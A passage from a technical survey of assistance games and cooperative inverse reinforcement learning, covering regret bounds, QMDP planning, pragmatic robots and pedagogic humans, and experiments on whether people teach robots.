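Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also ask whether a human and an assistant can learn to play well together if neither knows the other's policy at the start. They repeat the game for T rounds and measure the *assistance regret*,

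$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)})$$

The regret is a fraction α of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus what the players earned. Here α is 1 − 1/e. If the regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

The preference θ^(t) may change every round, whereas θ in a CIRL game stays fixed. The players therefore learn what each human action should mean, rather than the assistant gradually discovering one lasting goal. The assistant also sees the reward after each round, which the robot in a CIRL game does not. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave long interactions under a fixed preference as an open problem, so their guarantees don't carry over to the multi-step games of 2016 and 2018.

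In the basic method, the human runs a planner for both players, based on the preferences she has had so far, and plays her half of the current plan. The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action and updates it with the rewards that follow. The assistant needs to know only its own possible actions and the rewards it receives.

Each time the human's planner changes its plan, the assistant has to relearn what her actions mean. The planner changes plans about √T times, and its own regret grows like √T. An assistant that has to adapt to p changes has a regret of about √(Tp), so with p = √T the pair's regret grows like T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors.

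A shared code brings the rate down to √T. Before play starts, the human and the assistant agree on a random sequence of human actions that means "new plan". When her planner changes its plan, the human performs the sequence and then spells out the assistant's new policy. With two possible actions and a million rounds, the sequence takes 40 actions, which makes it very unlikely to occur by accident. In the game with two cups and three drinks, four more actions are enough to specify any of the nine policies. No method can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

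Cutting the average shortfall to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds at the T^(3/4) rate, but only about 100 times as many at the √T rate. The bounds also grow with the number of actions. With ten human actions and twenty replies, if the unstated constant is 1, the T^(3/4) bound is uninformative until more than 10^15 rounds have passed, and the √T bound is uninformative until roughly ten billion have. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose, so real performance could be much better.

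The basic method addresses the coordination problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left open in 2016, because the players need no prior agreement. But it works only if the human follows her algorithm exactly, and that algorithm involves sampling from a high-dimensional probability distribution, which a person could not do. The method could therefore work only if both players were machines.

The guarantees also require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. If an adversary can choose each preference after watching the earlier rounds, learning can fail. With three drinks and two cups, the players always have some drink they will get right with probability at most ½, because they randomise independently. The adversary chooses such a drink every round. The best fixed pair would have earned at least ⅔ per round, so the players fall short of it by at least ⅙ per round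 however long they play. The ½ limit is still above 63% of ⅔, but with five drinks and four cups, the same argument keeps the players slightly below the 63% standard.

### When trying everything is cheap

These results describe how the work grows as games get larger. When the human has few actions, as in many single-round games, a planner can check every policy the assistant could use. With three human actions and 100 possible replies to each, the assistant has a million policies, which a computer can check quickly, but ten human actions would raise that number to 10^20.

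If there are few goals, the planner can instead go through the human's policies and compute the assistant's best response to each. Two goals and ten human actions give only 100 policies, however many replies the assistant has. In a single round of the kitchen example, with two recipes and four actions for each player, the human has 16 decision rules and the assistant has 256 tables of replies. So the factor that the 2018 update removes is sometimes the smaller of the two, although the coordinator's extra actions compound over several rounds.

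A single round is hard only when there are many goals and many human actions. If the actions serve only as signals, the round is hard only if there are also more goals than signals, because otherwise the human can give each goal its own signal. Large games with the right structure can also be easy. In action-separable games, for example, one step of lookahead is enough.

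## Games that one step of lookahead solves

Many planners avoid the search over beliefs by assuming that the robot will know θ as soon as it has taken its next action. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) introduced this shortcut, called *QMDP*, for ordinary POMDPs. QMDP is usually only approximate, but in 2026 Lazarski and Fernández Fisac described a class of assistance games in which a two-player version is exact because the human's next action reveals her goal.

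### Planning as if the answer were about to arrive

QMDP solves the problem once for each possible goal, as though the robot knew it, and then averages the results using the robot's belief:

$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(s,b,a^R) = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, Q_\theta(s,a^R), \qquad Q_\theta(s,a^R) = r(s,a^R;\theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a^R)\, V_\theta(s')$$

Here V_θ(s′) is the most reward the robot could get from s′ if it knew θ, and r and T already include the human's fixed behaviour. The robot takes the action with the highest average.

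QMDP takes little computation because it needs only one alpha-vector per action instead of one for every conditional plan, as *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains. Its value estimate is never too low, since knowing the goal can't make the robot do worse, but it can be too high. In the two-step kitchen with the human of habit, QMDP assigns a value of 1 to opening with meat, because a robot that then learned the recipe could always finish the right dish. The true value, as before, is ¾, but meat is still the best opening and QMDP picks it.

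The optimism does real damage when the robot has to do something to find out the goal. Suppose a human wants tea or coffee with equal probability and says nothing unless asked. The robot can serve a drink, which ends the game and earns 1 if it is the right one. It can also ask, at a cost of 0.1, or wait for free. With γ = 0.95, QMDP values the options as follows:

- Serving either drink is worth 0.5.
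- Asking is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85.
- Waiting is worth 0.95, because QMDP assumes that the robot will know the answer next time anyway.

So the robot waits, and because waiting doesn't change its belief, it keeps waiting and never serves anything. A question can't score higher than waiting, which carries no penalty, however useful the answer would be. Without the option to wait, the robot would ask, but only because asking postpones the decision. It would be just as willing to take an uninformative action that postponed the decision for the same penalty.

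Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018) slightly overstate the problem in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*. In their example, an agent can open one of two doors, one of which hides a tiger, or listen, which lowers its reward by 1 and reveals where the tiger is. The formula gives listening a score of 99 and opening a door a score of 50, so QMDP listens, although they write that it never does. It stops listening if the agent can also wait without a penalty, which scores 100.

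### Helping before the goal is clear

QMDP suits tasks in which the human keeps supplying information without being asked. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applied it to a robot arm that a person steers with joysticks. The robot infers from the joystick movements which object the person wants, and adds its own movements.

At the time, robots usually predicted a single goal and helped only once they were confident in the prediction. A robot that averages over goals can start helping earlier. If the hand is directly between two objects, moving towards one means moving away from the other, so the robot holds back. If both objects lie ahead, moving forward helps with either, so the robot can do that even while it has no idea which one the person wants.

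Their name for the method, hindsight optimization, refers to a swap in the order of two operations. The robot should choose one policy that does best on average over the goals. The approximation chooses the best policy for each goal first and averages afterwards:

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,V^{\pi}_\theta(s) \;\le\; \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_\theta(s)$$

Javdani and colleagues consider the lack of information gathering partly an advantage. To gather information, a robot arm would move the user's hand to a place where different goals require very different movements, which would probably annoy the user.

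In their study, ten people with experience in robotics picked up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster and used the joysticks less with QMDP, which averages over goals, than with the predict-first method. But they felt more in control with the predict-first method and tended to prefer it, though the preference was not statistically significant. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) added a harder task, in which 23 people used a robot arm to spear bites of food. The predict-first method gave help only 31% of the time on average, and users preferred QMDP. QMDP therefore seems most useful when the task is hard enough that people welcome early help.

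*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) extended the approach to spoken instructions. Its system, CLIPS, assumes that the human has a joint plan for both players and expects the assistant to do its part. CLIPS computes such plans for each possible goal, and a large language model estimates how likely a human with each plan would be to give the instruction. CLIPS then uses Bayes' rule to combine these estimates with evidence from the human's actions, and chooses the assistant's move with QMDP.

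CLIPS doesn't use the assistant's own past actions as evidence about the human's goal. Otherwise, an assistant that had stood still so far could conclude that the human's plan didn't need its help.

In one puzzle, the human asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. CLIPS chooses the one that leads to both of the gems she might want. Across 30 puzzles of this kind, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 for a version that used only her words and 0.31 for one that used only her actions. The assistance tests used a simulated human. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that, because their assistant uses QMDP, it can't plan to ask a question, as people do when they are confused.

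### Humans who teach and robots that expect it

In both of these systems, the human reveals her goal only as a by-product of pursuing it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who takes the robot's inferences into account. She is *pedagogic*, meaning she prefers actions that will lead the robot to help her better. The robot is *pragmatic*, meaning it interprets her actions as chosen in this way.

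Their human is Boltzmann-rational and sees the robot's action before choosing her own:

$$\pi_H(a^H \mid s,b,a^R;\theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,b,a^H,a^R;\theta)\big), \qquad b'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a^H \mid s,b,a^R;\theta)\, b(\theta)$$

The two formulas depend on each other. Her Q-values depend on what the robot will do with its new belief b′, and b′ depends on how likely she was to act as she did. At every step of value iteration, the solver therefore has to find a *fixed point*, where her behaviour and the robot's interpretation of it are consistent.

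For example, suppose the human wants soup, but the robot believes she probably wants salad, which needs spinach. She waits on her second turn. A pragmatic robot infers that if she wanted salad, she would have added spinach to resolve its doubt, so it switches to soup. A *literal* robot assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe, so it doesn't make this inference and fails to make the soup.

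Fisac and colleagues also computed how often each kind of pair cooks the right meal when there are four equally likely recipes:

| Human | Literal robot, human who ignores its inferences | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| Boltzmann, β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| Boltzmann, β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Rational | 71% | 100% |

The advantage is large unless the human is very erratic. But each robot in the table faces a human who behaves exactly as it expects, so we can't tell from the figures how a pragmatic robot would do with someone who doesn't teach. There may also be more than one fixed point. As in the lava game, swapping the meanings of two signals, such as a red and a blue button, gives another consistent code.

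### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replace the fixed point with *level-k reasoning*, an idea from behavioural game theory. It starts with a player who doesn't think about the other at all, and builds each further player as a response to the one before. In their games the human moves first in each round, and the robot sees her move before replying. They use four levels:

- H0 is a human who acts as if she were alone.
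- R1 is a robot that assumes it is watching H0. It updates its belief by Bayes' rule and picks a reply by a Boltzmann rule.
- H2 is a human who expects R1, and picks the action that leads to the best result once R1 has replied.
- R3 is a robot that assumes it is watching H2. It updates its belief accordingly and picks the best reply.

Only R3 runs in the real world, and it simulates the other three. R1, H2 and R3 value each pair of actions as if both players would know θ from the next round on, which is QMDP's assumption applied to a team.

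In one example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes out of four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other, and each player will add one more. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

A human who works alone and wants the low shape has to start at the side. If she wants the tall shape, she can start with either block, so she starts at the side half the time. Let b be the probability that R1 gives to the low shape. When it sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

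$$b' = \frac{b \cdot 1}{b\cdot 1 + (1-b)\cdot \tfrac12} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is an upper limit because it assumes that the human never makes a mistake, and any doubt about that would weaken the evidence. A prior of 0.2 can rise only to 0.33. R1 still gives the tall shape the higher probability, so it completes that shape by putting its block on top. If the human starts on top instead, R1 gives the tall shape a probability of 1 and completes it by adding the block at the side. She gets the tall shape either way. The same happens for any prior below one third, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot *incorrigible* because she has no way to correct it.

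H2 compares her two options by predicting R1's reply. If R1 always took its best action, she would be indifferent, because both openings lead to the tall shape. This is why R1 follows a Boltzmann rule and sometimes picks the worse reply. With a prior of 0.2 and a β of 1 for R1, her options are worth:

| She wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

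A perfectly rational H2 therefore starts at the side only if she wants the low shape, and on top only if she wants the tall one. R3 knows this, so after seeing one block it is certain of her goal, whatever its prior was, and it completes the right shape every time.

The players also don't need to agree on a code in advance, because they both derive it from what H0 would do. That answers the worry about red and blue buttons, provided the human reasons the way the robot assumes she does.

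However, the example is a weak test of pragmatic inference, because R3 adds a block at the side in both cases. Both shapes need a block at the side, so a robot that ignored the human and always added one would do just as well with a human who knew this, since she could add the other block. The example does show that a literal interpretation can prevent the human from getting the shape she wants.

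### Why one round of reasoning can be optimal

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call a game *action-separable*, at a given world state and belief, if it meets two conditions. The first is that no action is best for H2 under two different goals, so each of her best actions for a goal signals that goal. The second is *zero-cost pedagogy*, which means that signalling doesn't reduce the team's total reward. Each signal for a goal θ, followed by the robot's best reply, must still lead to a total of V^O(s; θ), which is what the team could earn from state s if both players knew θ.

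In an action-separable game, R3 and a perfectly rational H2 form an optimal policy pair for the whole game, however many rounds remain. The proof has four steps:

1. No pair of policies can earn more than V^O(s; θ) for any θ, because a team that knows the goal can do anything that a less informed team can.
2. H2 sends a signal that belongs only to her goal, so R3 becomes certain of θ after one action.
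3. From then on both players know the goal. Since the signal cost nothing, they earn V^O(s; θ) in full, including all later rewards.
4. They therefore reach the upper limit for every goal. Since they share one reward, neither could gain by changing strategy alone.

The assumption behind QMDP holds in these games. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls policies based on QMDP inherently suboptimal, which is a fair warning about POMDPs in general but not about these games.

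The algorithm, called Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, checks both conditions. It computes R1's reply to each human action, then H2's best actions for each goal. If two goals share a best action, or if a signal has a cost, it reports failure. Otherwise it returns the list of signals for each goal, which is all that R3 needs. The running time is

$$O\big(|\Theta|\cdot|A^H|\cdot|A^R|\big)$$

With six recipes and four actions for each player, one step of lookahead takes on the order of 96 operations, while the 2016 coordinator would have to consider 16,384 actions in a single round. But the algorithm must first compute the fully informed values by solving an ordinary planning problem for the team under each goal, and another for H0 working alone. Those problems have no hidden information, but they can still be large if the world has many states.

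### Where the shortcut stops

The check can fail even when a perfect code exists, because the method can only make clearer a meaning that actions already have. In the earlier game where a red or a blue cup can signal tea or coffee, H0 chooses between the cups at random, so R1 learns nothing from the choice, H2 has no reason to prefer either cup, and the algorithm reports failure.

A game also fails the check whenever it has more goals than human actions, since each goal needs its own signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave open what to do when one action is best for several goals, so the robot can narrow down the goals but not identify the right one. In such games the robot may need several rounds to learn the goal, and one step of lookahead is again an approximation. Their own example fails the check at the start because the first block is the same for both shapes, so the result applies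 only once the first two blocks are in place.

R3's certainty depends on a nearly perfect human. By the formulas behind the table above, if R3's prior for the low shape is 0.2, its belief in that shape passes one half once H2's β reaches about 2.7, and is 0.71 at β = 5. If the prior is 0.01, β would have to be about 270 for the belief to pass one half. This is because H2 then gains less than 0.02 points by putting a block on top when she wants the tall shape, and she would have to do so about 99% of the time.

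A robot that takes the limit at face value treats every block at the side as proof that the human wants the low shape. Suppose it works with H0, who doesn't teach, and the low shape has a prior of 0.2. When she wants the tall shape, she starts at the side half the time, and the robot then builds the low one. The team earns 1.2 on average, whereas the literal robot would earn 1.6 with her. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots are worth having even if the model of the human is inaccurate, because they respond more to what she does. The example supports the claim about responsiveness, since even H0 now gets the low shape whenever she wants it. However, the robot makes mistakes when she wants the tall shape, which she wants more often.

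How often the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether people teach the way H2 does. The 2026 experiments didn't test this, since they consist of calculations for two shapes, with no human participants.

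## The teaching that solutions predict, and whether people do it

A pragmatic robot is useful only if people choose their actions partly to inform it. Solutions to CIRL games predict that a human who wants the best result will sometimes do slightly worse at the task to teach the robot. Researchers have tested this prediction mostly on simulated humans, and the few experiments with people give mixed results.

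### Teaching in the 2016 games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found an example in 2016, in a game small enough to solve by checking every option. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. The human first makes two items, in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

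A human who ignored the robot would make two of whichever item she valued more, and one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and a mixed pair is worth 1. But if the robot sees two staples, it makes 90 more, for a total of 46.92. If it sees a mixed pair, it makes 50 of each, for a total of 51, so the human ends up about 4 ahead by making the pair that is worth 0.02 less on its own.

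For any θ, two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ), two paperclips to 92θ, and a mixed pair to 51. The mixed pair is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. They use this example to prove that an expert demonstration isn't always the best response to a robot that uses IRL. Teaching raises the total only slightly here, from 69 to about 69.3 averaged over all values of θ.

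Their navigation experiment tested the idea in a larger game, with a program in place of the human. The program steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each game. The robot then started from a random square and steered itself. The reward in each square was a sum of known features, weighted by θ. An expert demonstration went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. An instructive demonstration also visited other areas of high reward. The program generated it by looking for a path with a high reward whose feature totals were close to those the robot would expect under the true θ.

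Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried 500 random values of θ with 3 features and 500 with 10. The instructive demonstrations did better on every measure, including how much reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. They worked best when the robot expected a moderately reliable human. A robot that expects random steering learns nothing from a path, and one that expects perfect steering can't distinguish between the many values of θ that share the same best path.

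They concluded that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, not ones that earn immediate reward. But the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, and few users know that.

### The cook who waits

The 2018 solver let Malik and colleagues look for teaching in games where both players keep acting. In their kitchen with two recipes, the robot starts by making meat. The human then makes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. A cook working alone would have no reason to waste a turn, but here the robot can infer from her waiting that she wants a sandwich. Each player then adds a portion of bread to finish it.

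Malik and colleagues say the person waits because any ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot. But in the two-step version of this game, Plan A showed that opening with bread identifies the sandwich just as well if the robot expects it. The solver picked one of several equally good codes, and a person who hadn't seen the solution would have to guess which one.

They also solved the same games for a human who acts as if alone and a robot that responds as well as it can, which is what IRL amounts to here. The teaching pair always made the right dish, while the other pair failed up to half the time, depending on the number of recipes. One reason is that the human picks at random among the ingredients her dish needs, and because the recipes share ingredients, her choice may not show which dish she wants. She also ignores what the robot is about to make. In the example as Malik and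 colleagues describe it, both players can start with meat, which spoils either dish before the robot has inferred anything. Some of the failures may therefore come from poor coordination rather than a lack of teaching.

### When the robot expects the wrong human

A robot's model of its user will often be wrong, so Malik and colleagues also tested robots with simulated humans who didn't match the robot's model, in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. The humans either taught or acted as if alone, and either always took their best action or followed a Boltzmann rule. The table gives the percentage of games in which each pair made the right dish.

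| Actual human | Robot expects rational teacher | Robot expects Boltzmann teacher | Robot expects rational non-teacher | Robot expects Boltzmann non-teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Boltzmann teacher | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| Rational non-teacher | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| Boltzmann non-teacher | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

On average across the four robots, pairs with a human teacher succeeded more than 90% of the time, even when she made mistakes. Pairs with a non-teacher succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she wasn't. The robot's expectations mattered much less. For example, a robot that expected a rational non-teacher did perfectly when paired with a rational teacher.

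The small differences in the table are unreliable. A robot trained for the rational non-teacher is supposed to be the best response to her, so it should do at least as well with her as any other robot. It scored 70%, but a robot that expected a teacher scored 74%. Gaps of that size must therefore come from chance or an imperfect solver. The large differences are a problem for designers, because most of the benefit comes from the human's half of the solution, which nobody can program.

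### Twelve people in a virtual kitchen

To see whether people would supply that half, Malik and colleagues ran what they called a "very preliminary" pilot study. The 12 participants were aged 18 to 25, and ten were men and ten had a technical background. Each participant played an on-screen cooking game with two virtual robots, one trained with CIRL and one with IRL. The game had three ingredients and two steps, and participants saw the robot's move before making their own. Each person played once with each robot at two, three, four and five recipes.

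Across all the games, the CIRL robot's advantage over the IRL robot was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The CIRL robot did significantly better with five recipes, but about the same with two, three or four. Nine of the 12 participants found the CIRL robot easier to work with, and ten preferred it.

The five-recipe result comes from only 12 games per robot. The experimenters also told participants that one robot was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that did not, so the study can't show whether people teach without a prompt, and the labels may have influenced the ratings. Many participants said they behaved much the same with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients that would quickly rule out the wrong recipes. If participants did teach both robots the same way, the CIRL robot's advantage came from making better use of that teaching. The paper's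 appendix calls the results strong evidence that CIRL works better than IRL in practice, but 12 people are far too few to support that conclusion.

There is better evidence that people change their behaviour when they teach another person. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) recruited 60 people online for each of two experiments. In the second, participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour was either safe or lost them two points. One group just had to reach the goal. The other knew that someone else would learn from watching their route and apply the lesson to a different grid.

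The people who were teaching visited a wider variety of safe colours and often doubled back over them. They returned to a square 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the first group. As in the simulated kitchen, teaching helped even a literal learner. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching, recovered the true rewards better from the teachers' routes than from the first group's.

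### The case for the literal robot

If literal robots benefit from teaching too, it is less obvious that anyone should build pragmatic ones. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that the literal robot is the safer choice. They prove that in any game with a shared payoff U,

$$U(H_{ped},R_{prag}) \ge U(H_{ped},R_{lit}) \ge U(H_{lit},R_{lit}) \ge U(H_{lit},R_{prag})$$

where the pedagogic human H_ped teaches the literal robot and the literal human H_lit doesn't teach. The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is the best response to the teacher. The second holds because the teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to the literal human.

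In their example, a robot watches someone cross a park to find out whether people may walk on the grass. If it is allowed, a literal human walks on the grass half the time and a teacher always does. Suppose the robot first considers both answers equally likely, and the person takes the pavement. The literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third. The pragmatic robot lowers it to zero, so if the person wasn't teaching, the robot may be certain that grass is forbidden when it is allowed.

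According to the ranking, a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a non-teacher. But these pairs have different humans in them, and a designer chooses only the robot. If a fraction p of users teach, the pragmatic robot is better on average when

$$p\,[U(H_{ped},R_{prag}) - U(H_{ped},R_{lit})] > (1-p)\,[U(H_{lit},R_{lit}) - U(H_{lit},R_{prag})]$$

The theorem guarantees that neither bracket is negative, but it doesn't say which is larger. That depends on the game and on the people.

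Milli and Dragan's evidence about people casts more doubt on pragmatic robots than their theorem does. They tested a literal robot and a pragmatic robot on the routes people took in Ho and colleagues' second experiment. With simulated teachers, the pragmatic robot identified the rewards more accurately, as expected. With the real routes, the literal robot did slightly better even for the people who were trying to teach, but the difference was not statistically significant.

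Part of the reason is that people vary. The teaching model fitted better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate in the simulation, so real people must also differ from the models in other ways.

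When Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a blend of the two models, it predicted people's routes far better but inferred the rewards no more accurately. A model can predict well by capturing habits unrelated to the goal, such as a preference for turning left, and still be wrong about the few actions that distinguish one goal from another. Their numerical example is weaker than this argument, since the worse predictor makes the better inferences only because its errors happen to offset a prior that doesn't match the data.

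### Testing the claim that pragmatic robots are easier to steer

With this criticism in mind, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argued that pragmatic robots respond more to people, and so leave them more control, even with an inaccurate model.

Their block-building game, with its low and tall shapes, allows a test. Let b be the prior probability that the human wants the low shape, and suppose it is below one third, so that the literal robot always completes the tall one. From the payoffs in their example, the average rewards are:

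| | Human who teaches | Human who acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 2 | 1 + b |
| Literal robot | 2 − 2b | 2 − 2b |

The claim about control holds in this game, since only the pragmatic robot lets the human choose between the shapes. But the pragmatic robot earns more on average only if the share of people who teach is above (1 − 3b)/(1 − b). The threshold is 50% when b is 0.2, 78% when b is 0.1 and 98% when b is 0.01. The rarer the goal that the literal robot ignores, the more often the pragmatic robot will wrongly interpret a move as a request for it.

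Repeated use favours the pragmatic robot. Someone who wanted the tall shape and got the low one can start on top next time without losing anything, but someone who wanted the low shape from a literal robot has no such remedy. The argument from control is therefore strongest when mistakes do little harm and people can try again, and it weakens as the first mistake becomes more serious.

### People who don't yet know what they like

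All the humans so far have known θ, as the definition of a CIRL game requires. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. In each round, a simulated human asks for one of four options, and the robot chooses that option or another. Only the human then sees whether the chosen option pays 1 or 0. Each option has its own fixed chance of paying 1, which the human must learn over 50 rounds.

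A robot that assumes this human already knows what she likes can leave her worse off than if she had no help. Suppose that she tries a new arrangement for her desk once, has a bad day and goes back to the old one. The robot sees her ask repeatedly for the old arrangement, concludes that she prefers it and never lets her discover that the new one is better. In the simulations, a human who usually asked for whatever had worked best so far gained 2.13 points with a robot that modelled her learning correctly. With a robot that assumed she already knew the best option, she lost 3.95 points compared with having no help. The same assumption did harm with four of the five learning strategies that Chan and colleagues tried.

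Skill at learning did not make a simulated human easier to help. One simulated human repeated her last choice if it had given a reward and switched at random if it hadn't. Alone, she kept returning to bad options. But her next request always revealed whether the last option had given a reward, so the robot could reconstruct every reward and choose well for her. Together they scored 3.5 points less than they would have by always choosing the best option, close to the 3.2-point shortfall of the best strategy without help. The robot benefits from how informative the human's actions are, whether or not she means to teach. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real people may not learn in any of these ways.

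### Helping people to teach

Recent experiments also tend to tell people to teach. In the user study for *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants are told to demonstrate only what a robot arm doesn't understand as it learns to carry a mug of coffee. People may see themselves as communicating even without such instructions. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) cites evidence that people who train a learning program with rewards tend to use the rewards as messages, although the program treats them only as reinforcement. A more direct test would be to give people a task of their own and an assistant, without mentioning teaching, and observe whether they teach anyway.

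Milli and Dragan suggested building robots that are easier to teach. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, tried something similar with a virtual learner. The teacher had to convey a rule for sorting cards into two bins, for example by colour. The researchers expected teachers to keep placing cards that fit the rule and to neglect cards that would exclude alternatives, such as sorting by shape. Their learner therefore estimates what the teacher believes it knows. When that belief seems wrong, the learner displays a correction, for instance that the rule seems to be about colour but could still be about shape.

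Thirty people each taught this learner and two simpler ones. They chose significantly more informative cards with the learner that tracked their beliefs, and rated its feedback as more useful. But they felt no more confident in it, and many found the three learners equally easy to teach or couldn't tell them apart. Choosing better cards only slightly reduced the number people needed, and didn't shorten the sessions.

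## Fixing a model of the human and learning the assistant

The experiments with people leave it unclear how much users adapt to a robot, but the planners of 2016 and 2018 derive the human's behaviour from the robot's plan. A designer can instead take a model of how people act, from theory or recordings, and hold it fixed while computing the robot's strategy. This second reduction to a POMDP has made much larger games feasible, including one with about 10^400 goals, but it produces a best response to one modelled person rather than an optimal policy pair.

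### The assistance POMDP

Fern and colleagues wrote the human's policy into the definition of their hidden-goal problems. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) with showing, in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, that the same step works for assistance games in general. Once the human's policy π_H is fixed, finding the robot's best response is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP, which Laidlaw and colleagues call the *assistance POMDP*.

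Its hidden states are the pairs (s, θ), its actions are the robot's own actions, and its observations are the human's action and the new world state. Their probabilities are

$$P(s', a^H \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the robot's later plans, so the ordinary Bellman backup and belief update apply. The earlier two-step kitchen example with the human of habit was an assistance POMDP, and its solution was Plan A, which has value ¾.

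The 2016 coordinator chose the human's decision rule as well as the robot's actions, whereas the planner in an assistance POMDP chooses only the robot's actions. With two ingredients and six recipes, the coordinator had 2,187 actions and the assistance POMDP has three. The human can still react to what the robot has done, because she sees the meat it puts on the counter, but she can't react to what it is going to do or how it will interpret her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this difference between their work and that of Fern and colleagues. They treated the human as a decision-maker because they considered that crucial to modelling her incentive to teach.

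The pair cannot gain the remaining ¼ in the kitchen while the human's habits are fixed, because she would have to adapt to Plan A. As *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* notes, the two strategies in an optimal pair are best responses to each other. Solving the assistance POMDP therefore gives the assistant's strategy from an optimal pair only if the human model happens to be the human's strategy in that pair.

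An advantage of fixing the human model is that it keeps the two players from inventing a code. If a program optimises both players together, they may settle on an arbitrary convention that no user knows, such as a red cup meaning tea. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) ran this risk in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* by training an assistant jointly with a simulated partner. If the human model instead comes from recordings of people, the robot has to learn the conventions people already have.

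How hard the remaining problem is depends on the human. In the worst case it is still PSPACE-hard, but some humans make it easy. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied a human who says nothing for a while and then reveals her whole reward function at once. If she does so with probability p at each step, the assistant's value before it knows whether she will speak is

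$$W(s) = p\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_\theta(s)\big] + (1-p)\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(s)\big] + \gamma \max_{a^R} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^R)\, W(s')\Big)$$

where V*_θ(s) is the most the assistant can earn from s once it knows θ, and the averages are over the initial distribution of θ. This is a planning problem with no hidden information. Its solution balances what is probably good now against keeping many goals within reach, like a cook who chops onions before the first customer has ordered. If p is 1 from the next step on, the calculation becomes QMDP.

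In most applications, the designer isn't given the human's policy, π_H. Fern and colleagues start by assuming that the user is close to rational, then update their estimate of her policy by Bayes' rule as she acts. Laidlaw and colleagues, whose program AssistanceZero is the largest attempt so far to fix a model of the human and learn the assistant, use recordings of people instead.

### What the human's policy may depend on

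Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the human chooses her actions from the world state and θ alone. They write that previous results show that some optimal human policy has this form, and cite the 2016 CIRL paper. But the corollary in that paper is weaker, because it guarantees an optimal pair of policies that depends on the state *and on the robot's belief*. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac accordingly include the belief in their formula for the human's optimal policy.

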